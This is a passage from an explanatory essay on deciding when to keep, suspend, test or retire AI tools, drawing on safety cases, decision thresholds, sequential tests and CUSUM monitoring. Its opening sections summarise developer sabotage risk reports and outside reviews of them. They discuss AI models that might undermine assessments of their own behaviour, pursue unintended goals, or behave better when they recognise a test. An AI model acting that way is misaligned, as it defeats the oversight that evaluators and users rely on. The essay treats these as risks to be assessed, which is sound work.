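The closest equivalents for AI models are developers' risk reports. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of actions that could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's later *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 claims that the model could not undermine the assessment of its own behaviour. If a later model could, a perfect result in the same assessment would be much weaker evidence.

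UL 4600, a US safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, adds measurements called *safety performance indicators* to this kind of argument. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who helped create the standard, has promoted their use. Each indicator has a threshold and is tied to a particular claim in the safety case. When the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds, even if no one has been hurt.

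A hospital's safety case for a triage tool might claim that within an hour, nurses examine at least 95% of the patients whom the tool rates as low-risk, which gives them a chance to catch wrong ratings. If the hospital finds that the share has dropped to 70%, the claim is false. The tool may be as accurate as ever, so its average accuracy would not reveal the problem. But 30% of its low-risk patients now go without a timely examination, six times the share that the claim allows. The hospital has a reason to add nurses or rely less on the tool before a patient comes to harm.

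Crossing a threshold is a clear violation only if the vendor had promised to stay within it.

A system can also cross a threshold by chance. If a car's safety case allows an average of one near miss per 10,000 miles, a car that exactly meets this standard will still have three or more in about 8% of 10,000-mile periods. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance how much evidence they need before they give up the claim that the car meets the standard.

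Some thresholds for AI models are hard to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. But if a developer and an outside reviewer with extensive access can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, that threshold can't reliably trigger action.

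### Why METR agreed with a conclusion but not the case for it

METR also reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that this posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, said their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training.

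The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions. A company with a veto has more reason to block criticism than praise, so the published criticism is, if anything, more credible than the agreement.

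In Pollock's terms, Jurkovic and colleagues undercut Anthropic's argument without rebutting its conclusion. METR (2026) had done something similar in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on whether Opus 4.6 or weaker models could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey provided little evidence about the risk even without this error. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence that the model could not do such research, including METR's own tests.

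A safety argument that depends on what a model can't do may fail for a more capable successor, even if nobody finds anything wrong with either model. Suppose, for example, there is a 10% chance that a model has harmful goals, a 1% chance that it could then carry out a catastrophic plan, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The combined risk is 0.05%. If the successor has a 50% chance of being able to carry out the plan and nothing else changes, the risk is 2.5%, 50 times higher. To bring it back to 0.05% without improving the safeguards, the developer would have to cut the probability of harmful goals from 10% to 0.2%. According to METR, Anthropic's methods were not good enough to show a probability that low.

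The predecessor's clean record would not add much reassurance either. It mainly shows that a less capable model caused no catastrophe, which one would expect whether or not that model had harmful goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), based on a March version of the Opus 4.6 report, drew some of its confidence from several weeks of use without a major incident. That confidence should not automatically extend to a more capable model.

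The October review is therefore a poor reason for a hospital to stop using a current model to summarise records. METR was assessing the risk of catastrophes, not of bad summaries, and thought it was low. But the hospital could reasonably refuse to let a vendor use the old model's record to justify switching to a much stronger model, particularly one that can act on its own.

### Doubts that apply to every system

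A critic could object that undercutting evidence exists against every system, because no test covers everything and conditions always change. A determined opponent could therefore use it to get rid of any product. Judge Lin made a similar point when noting that the Pentagon's fear of hidden changes to Claude applied to other AI models as well.

The best reply is that a doubt supports switching to an alternative only if it counts less against the alternative than against the current system. So the same doubt can be a good reason to switch to one alternative and no reason to switch to another.

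| Doubt | Alternative with the same problem | Alternative that may avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 changed what a fever means | Another sepsis model that relies on fever | Clinicians who know which patients have COVID-19 |
| Nobody has published the safety tests | Another new tool without published tests | The procedures that controllers used before |
| The model may recognise tests | Another advanced model | Software too simple to recognise a test |
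| Filters may not be running | Another vendor's unchecked filters | Filters that an outsider has checked |

An alternative that avoids one problem isn't necessarily better overall. Simple software can't recognise a test but may summarise records badly, and clinicians may be too busy to notice sepsis. People can also behave differently when observed, as a nurse may work more carefully while an inspector is on the ward.

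A doubt that applies equally to every AI model may be a reason for a hospital to add human checks to all of them or to keep AI out of a particular task, even though it gives the hospital no reason to prefer one vendor to another. A vendor about to lose a contract to a competitor can therefore fairly point out that the other models have the same problem, but this is a poor defence when the hospital is deciding whether to use AI at all.

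A fair comparison of vendors also has to allow for how much each has disclosed. Anthropic published the limitations of its report and METR's criticism of the report, so its customers can list many specific doubts. Customers of a competitor that published nothing would have a much shorter list, even if its models were worse. Buyers who simply count known weaknesses will favour the secretive company and encourage other vendors to disclose less. They should instead ask both vendors the same questions and treat a refusal to answer as a lack of assurance.

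## Where to set the threshold, and whether to check, suspend or retire

A doubt about a system can be reasonable and still be too small to act on. The threshold for acting depends on how much an organisation would lose by giving up a sound system compared with keeping a defective one.

### A threshold based on two costs

Suppose a tool is worth B dollars a year more to a hospital than its best replacement. If it has a serious defect, the defect will cost the hospital L dollars over the year. If p is the probability of such a defect, keeping the tool is worth B − pL more, on average, than replacing it. This is negative, and the hospital should withdraw the tool, when:

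p > B/L

If B is $240,000 and L is $5 million, the threshold is 4.8%. Say the hospital starts with a 1% chance of a defect and then finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. The probability rises to 2.9%, so the hospital should keep the tool, which is still worth about $93,000 more than the replacement on average. With a likelihood ratio of 10, the probability rises to 9.2%, and keeping the tool would lose about $219,000 on average. The hospital should then withdraw the tool without concluding that it is defective, because it is still more than 90% likely to be sound.

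The doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the same rule in 1975 for treating patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give their formula for the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat:

threshold = 1/(1 + benefit/harm)

The benefit is the good done by treating a patient who has the disease, and the harm is the harm done by treating one who doesn't. Withdrawing a defective tool has a benefit of L − B, because the hospital avoids the loss L but gives up the tool's advantages B. Withdrawing a sound tool has a harm of B. Putting these into the formula gives a threshold of B/L.

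Medical thresholds can vary widely with the stakes. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be almost certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy. Few doctors calculate a threshold. Djulbegovic and colleagues say that the model's thresholds have typically seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors use.

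### What can move the threshold

The rule assumes that the replacement has no comparable defect, that switching costs nothing and that the hospital cares equally about a dollar gained and a dollar lost. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption or figure at a time.

| Change to the example | Threshold | Decision at 2.9% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | Keep |
| A competitor's tool is nearly as good, so B is only $60,000 | 1.2% | Withdraw |
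| The replacement has a 2% chance of an equally costly defect | 6.8% | Keep |
| Switching costs $60,000 | 6.0% | Keep |
| The hospital gives losses from a defect double weight | 2.4% | Withdraw |

Two hospitals can therefore have the same evidence about the same tool and rightly make different decisions. The US government could exclude Kaspersky on limited evidence partly because agencies could easily buy other antivirus software, which made B small.

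Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same risk twice. Suppose a hospital's tool has a 3% chance of having a fault, and half of such faults would lead to a $10 million loss. The hospital can use a 3% chance of losing $5 million on average, or a 1.5% chance of losing $10 million. If it combines 1.5% with $5 million, it allows twice for the chance that a fault does no harm and underestimates the expected loss by half.

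### Suspending a tool to test it

So far the hospital could only keep the tool or replace it. Now suppose it can also suspend the tool for a month and run a test that catches 80% of defects but also fails 5% of sound tools. The hospital restores the tool if it passes and retires it if it fails.

At a 2.9% probability of a defect, there is a 92.8% chance that the tool passes and earns $220,000 over the remaining eleven months. There is also a 0.59% chance that it passes despite a defect and costs the hospital $5 million:

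0.928 × $220,000 − 0.0059 × $5,000,000 ≈ $175,000

| Probability of a defect | Keep | Suspend and test | Retire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $215,000 | $203,000 | $0 |
| 2.9% | $93,000 | $175,000 | $0 |
| 9.2% | −$219,000 | $102,000 | $0 |
| 25% | −$1,010,000 | −$82,000 | $0 |

Suspending is the best of the three choices when the chance of a defect is between about 0.8% and 18%. Pauker and Kassirer's later work includes a similar pair of thresholds. According to *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, doctors should do nothing below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and investigate in between. Because the hospital's range is so wide, it doesn't need a precise estimate. If one manager thinks the chance of a defect is 2% and another thinks it is 12%, both should want the test.

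If the probability of a defect is 25% before the check, a pass would lower it only to 6.6%, which is still too high to restore the tool. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* argues more generally that a test is useful only if its result is likely to affect what doctors do.

The calculation assumes that the test is free and that a missed defect would cause its whole loss in the remaining eleven months. At 2.9%, suspending is still better than keeping the tool if the test costs up to about $82,000. The test's ability to find defects matters more. If it catches only 20% of them, perhaps because a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, suspending is worth about $90,000, slightly less than keeping the tool.

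Sometimes a hospital can test a tool while staff keep using it. If any loss would be spread evenly over the year, a month of use is worth B/12 − pL/12, which is positive whenever p is below the original threshold of 4.8%. The hospital should therefore suspend the tool during the test only if p is above that threshold. Under this assumption, when p is 2.9%, testing the tool in use is worth about $185,000, compared with $177,000 for suspending it first. When p is 9.2%, a month of use would lose about $18,000.

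### Deciding when enough evidence has come in

A test can stop as soon as the results are clear. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for this, the sequential probability ratio test, which he published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The tester updates the likelihood ratio after each result and stops when the ratio is high enough to reject the system or low enough to accept it.

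For example, a hospital wants to know whether a tool makes mistakes in 5% of its summaries, as it used to, or in 10%. Each mistake is twice as likely from the worse tool, so it doubles the ratio. Each correct summary multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. If the hospital accepts a 5% chance of rejecting the better tool and a 20% chance of accepting the worse one, Wald's limits are:

- reject at (1 − 0.20)/0.05 = 16
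- accept at 0.20/(1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.21

Four mistakes in a row at the start would be enough to reject the tool, and 29 correct summaries in a row to accept it. The hospital would need to check roughly 80 to 100 summaries on average, while a fixed-sample test with the same error rates would need about 150. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

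In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied the method to past records, including those of Harold Shipman's older patients. Shipman was an English doctor who murdered many of his patients, and the method could have raised the alarm well before he was caught.

### Monitoring a tool that may get worse

Wald's test assumes that the tool was either good or bad from the start. If a tool worked well for a year and then declined, the favourable evidence from that year could delay detection for a long time. The *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, solves this problem by keeping the running total from falling below zero.

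Suppose the hospital checks 20 summaries a week. Each week, it adds the number of mistakes it finds to a running total, subtracts 1.5, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. An alarm sounds when the total reaches 3. If the hospital finds three, two and three mistakes in the first three weeks, the total goes to 1.5, then 2, then 3.5, so the alarm sounds in the third week.

| Alarm rule | Average time to a false alarm, if 5% of summaries have mistakes | Average time to detect a rise to 10% |
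|---|---|---|
| Three or more mistakes in one week | 13 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Four or more mistakes in one week | 63 weeks | 7.5 weeks |
| CUSUM reaches 3 | 60 weeks | 5.7 weeks |

Requiring four mistakes instead of three makes false alarms much rarer but more than doubles the delay. CUSUM has about as few false alarms as the four-mistake rule and detects the decline almost two weeks sooner, because it also counts a series of slightly bad weeks. It has the same trade-off, since a higher limit would mean fewer false alarms and a longer delay.

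A vendor can make any monitor look fast by letting it raise more false alarms. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies CUSUM to text from language models, avoids this by setting every detector to the same average time between false alarms before comparing their detection delays.

A threshold that works in one hospital may not work in another. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) used CUSUM on simulated data to watch for growing differences in a model's error rates between groups of patients. False alarms and missed changes depended far more on the simulated set of patients than on the disease. The size of this effect in real hospitals is unknown, but a hospital should at least test a threshold on its own records before using it.

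Often nobody knows quickly whether an output was right, but it is still possible to track how often a tool reports each finding. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, did this for two commercial tools on past chest X-rays from two hospital trusts in the UK's National Health Service. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, looked for the odds of a positive result doubling or halving, and set the alarm threshold so that the chance of a false alarm was about 5%. Most findings were stable at the one trust with usable data. This kind of monitoring can miss a serious decline, though, because the rate of positive results doesn't change if a tool starts to miss ten tumours a month and wrongly flags ten healthy patients instead.

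An alarm should normally lead to an investigation, not automatic withdrawal of the tool. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* advises hospitals to look for the cause and then decide whether the tool needs correcting. If the cause is dataset shift, a replacement might have the same problem.

### How the stakes set the standard of proof

The threshold formula expresses an older philosophical argument in numbers. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should demand stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

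Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists needn't accept hypotheses at all, since they can report a probability and leave the decision to others. For example, a tester could tell the hospital that a tool has a 2.9% chance of being defective, and managers could compare that with their threshold.

Rudner had already replied that settling on a probability also means accepting a claim, namely that the probability is 2.9%. Heather Douglas strengthened this reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by showing how many smaller judgements come before the final number. In her example, pathologists examined rat liver slides to find out whether dioxin, a toxic chemical, causes cancer, and disagreed about which growths were malignant. Counting borderline cases as cancer makes researchers less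 likely to miss a real danger but more likely to find one that doesn't exist.

Someone who tests an AI tool makes the same kind of choice when deciding, for example, whether a summary that says "allergic to antibiotics" is wrong if the patient is allergic only to penicillin. A strict tester will report a higher error rate than a lenient one, and a manager who sees only the rate won't know why. The tester should publish the rule for borderline cases and, if possible, the results under both a strict and a lenient rule.

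Douglas later distinguished between using values to decide how much evidence is enough and using them as if they were evidence. A hospital that fears a lawsuit can reasonably withdraw a tool at 3% instead of 5%, but the lawsuit's cost doesn't make the tool any more likely to be defective. Managers who forget this may tell staff that the tool was probably faulty, when they were only unwilling to take the risk.

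### Precaution, and Sunstein's objection to it

The *precautionary principle* says that people should sometimes act against a serious danger before they have proof. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This mild version is compatible with the threshold rule, under which a hospital withdraws a tool that has a 9.2% chance of being defective.

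Stronger versions of the precautionary principle forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that these versions give no guidance, because every option carries risks. A hospital that keeps an unproven sepsis tool may miss patients because of the tool's faults, but removing it may mean missing patients the tool would have caught. A rule against any choice not shown to be safe would forbid both. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

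His objection is persuasive for a tool whose possible harms resemble those of its replacement. It is weaker when one option could cause a catastrophe and the other couldn't. Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. If L rises from $5 million to $5 billion and B stays at $240,000, the threshold falls to about 1 in 21,000. Ordinary testing will rarely show that a probability is that low, so the developer would have to prove safety before anyone used the system. This conclusion holds only if the replacement would avoid the catastrophe.

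### Why organisations rarely correct a wrongful withdrawal

An organisation that keeps using a tool it wrongly trusts will probably see it fail eventually, but one that wrongly rejects a tool stops seeing how well it works. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the second problem the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They show that repeating what has worked biases people and organisations against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or new ones.

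Suppose many hospitals use a tool that makes mistakes in 5% of summaries, which they consider acceptable. Each hospital checks 20 summaries every quarter and permanently drops the tool if it finds three or more mistakes. After ten quarters, about 54% of the hospitals will have dropped the tool by chance. The rule would also remove 98% of tools with a 10% error rate over the same period, so managers might think it works very well.

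*Why So Cynical?* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2010) tested a similar idea about trust between people. According to *The Trust Gap*, 120 participants watched short videos of 56 people and decided whether to give each of them €7.50. The money would grow to €30, and the other person could keep it all or return half. Participants expected 52% to return half, but 80% did. When participants learned every person's choice, even for the people they had not trusted, their estimate rose to 71%.

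People in such games trust strangers more often than their pessimistic expectations justify. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, describe two earlier studies in which only 30% of participants should have handed over their money, given their expectations and their willingness to gamble, but 64% did in one study and 56% in the other. The researchers think people are reluctant to insult a stranger by withholding trust. If so, undeserved pessimism may reduce trust in software more than trust in people, because people don't worry about insulting software.

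The problem remains when users withdraw only partly. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the hot stove effect to people who use a disliked option less instead of avoiding it completely. A hospital that cuts a tool's use from 1,000 patients a month to 50 will need 20 months to collect the evidence it used to get in one. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) argue that the effect can also operate in groups. If early users give a good product bad reviews, fewer people try it, so fewer can correct its reputation.

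### Learning after a withdrawal

After withdrawing a tool, or after conditions change, a hospital can record the tool's output without showing it to staff, which is called *shadow running*. The hospital can then compare the output with what happened to patients, much as Fetchenhauer and Dunning's participants learned about people they had not trusted. A summariser or a warning system is easy to test this way. But shadow running doesn't show how staff would respond to the output, and it is unsuitable if the doubt concerns privacy, because the vendor would still receive patients' data.

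Giving dropped tools a way back into use also lets bad tools return. If hospitals in the earlier example kept running a dropped tool without acting on its output, and restored it after one good quarter, a tool with a 5% error rate would be in use about 92% of the time, but a tool with a 10% error rate would be in use 68% of the time. Without a way back, almost every hospital would have dropped the second tool for good. Denrell and March make the general point that protecting against the rejection of good options also makes people more likely to stay with bad ones.

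A more demanding test for restarting reduces this drawback. When the hospital writes down the question behind a suspension, it should add what result would settle it, who will decide and by what date. Suppose the hospital is worried that the tool now omits allergies from 5% of summaries instead of the usual 1%. It could agree to restore the tool if it finds no more than five omissions in 200 shadow summaries, and otherwise to retire it. The tool would pass 98% of the time if its omission rate were still 1%, and 6% of the time if the rate had risen to 5%.

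Setting the criteria for a tool's return in advance stops managers from asking for more evidence each time it passes, or excusing each failure. It also lets the vendor know what to fix. Oregon published no test or date for ending the pause of its foster-care algorithm. Even after Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026, outsiders could not tell which changes had been enough. The criteria should also match the reason for the withdrawal. If the concern was where the vendor stores its data, 200 accurate summaries don't resolve it.

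### What retirement costs users

People can depend on a system in ways that its owner's accounts don't show. For *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn collected 307,717 posts from five Reddit communities about chatbots and AI companions. They used a language model to find posts about losing a companion or seeing one change, and analysed about 800 posts in detail. People who described a companion in human terms often wrote about intense grief, while those who treated it as a service were more likely to be annoyed.

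Users who thought the change was reversible often got stuck trying to bring the old companion back. One kept loading saved conversations into the chatbot, knowing that "she will glitch, and die again". Those who thought it was final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on. This is a reason not to leave a suspension open-ended. A pause that makes sense for a hospital tool may be hard on a companion's users if nobody tells them whether or when it will end.

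Poonsiriwong and colleagues also report that people who ended the relationship themselves found more closure. That finding is less certain, because their summary of common patterns lists repeated attempts to fix things under every kind of ending, including those users chose. People who post about a loss may also be more upset than those who don't.

Companies can reduce some of this harm by giving notice and letting users save their conversations. Zhang and Xie recommend notice of updates and more user control. They also describe how the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play in 2023, and how a public outcry eventually led the company to restore it. Users' distress raises the threshold for switching, but it doesn't justify keeping a dangerous companion running, because a large enough risk can still exceed that threshold.

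### What remains after a system has gone

Retiring a system doesn't undo the decisions people made with it. In *The Algorithmic Imprint* (2022), Upol Ehsan and colleagues introduced the term *algorithmic imprint* for these lasting effects. They studied the algorithm used to standardise grades for A-levels, the British school exams, after the pandemic cancelled them in 2020. Officials dropped the algorithm after protests and replaced its grades, whereas Johnson and colleagues found that most owners left past decisions alone. But Ehsan and colleagues interviewed people in Bangladesh, where students also take A-levels, and found that the algorithm's effects on students, teachers and parents had outlasted it.

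If a hospital retires a tool because of a doubt, it may not know whether there are any bad decisions to correct. It can find out by checking a sample. Suppose the tool wrote 12,000 summaries, and the hospital fears that one in 200 omitted an allergy, which would affect 60 patients. If the fear is right, checking 600 summaries chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. If the hospital finds one, it should check the rest. Otherwise, it can be fairly confident that omissions were rarer than it feared.

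The hospital can do this only if it has kept the records. Luis and colleagues could report how the X-ray tools' output changed over time at only one of their two trusts, because the platform had deleted the other's raw data after 30 days. Before an organisation retires a system, it should therefore save the inputs, the outputs and the version in use, as far as privacy rules allow. It could also use these records to discover that the system had been sound and retiring it was a mistake.
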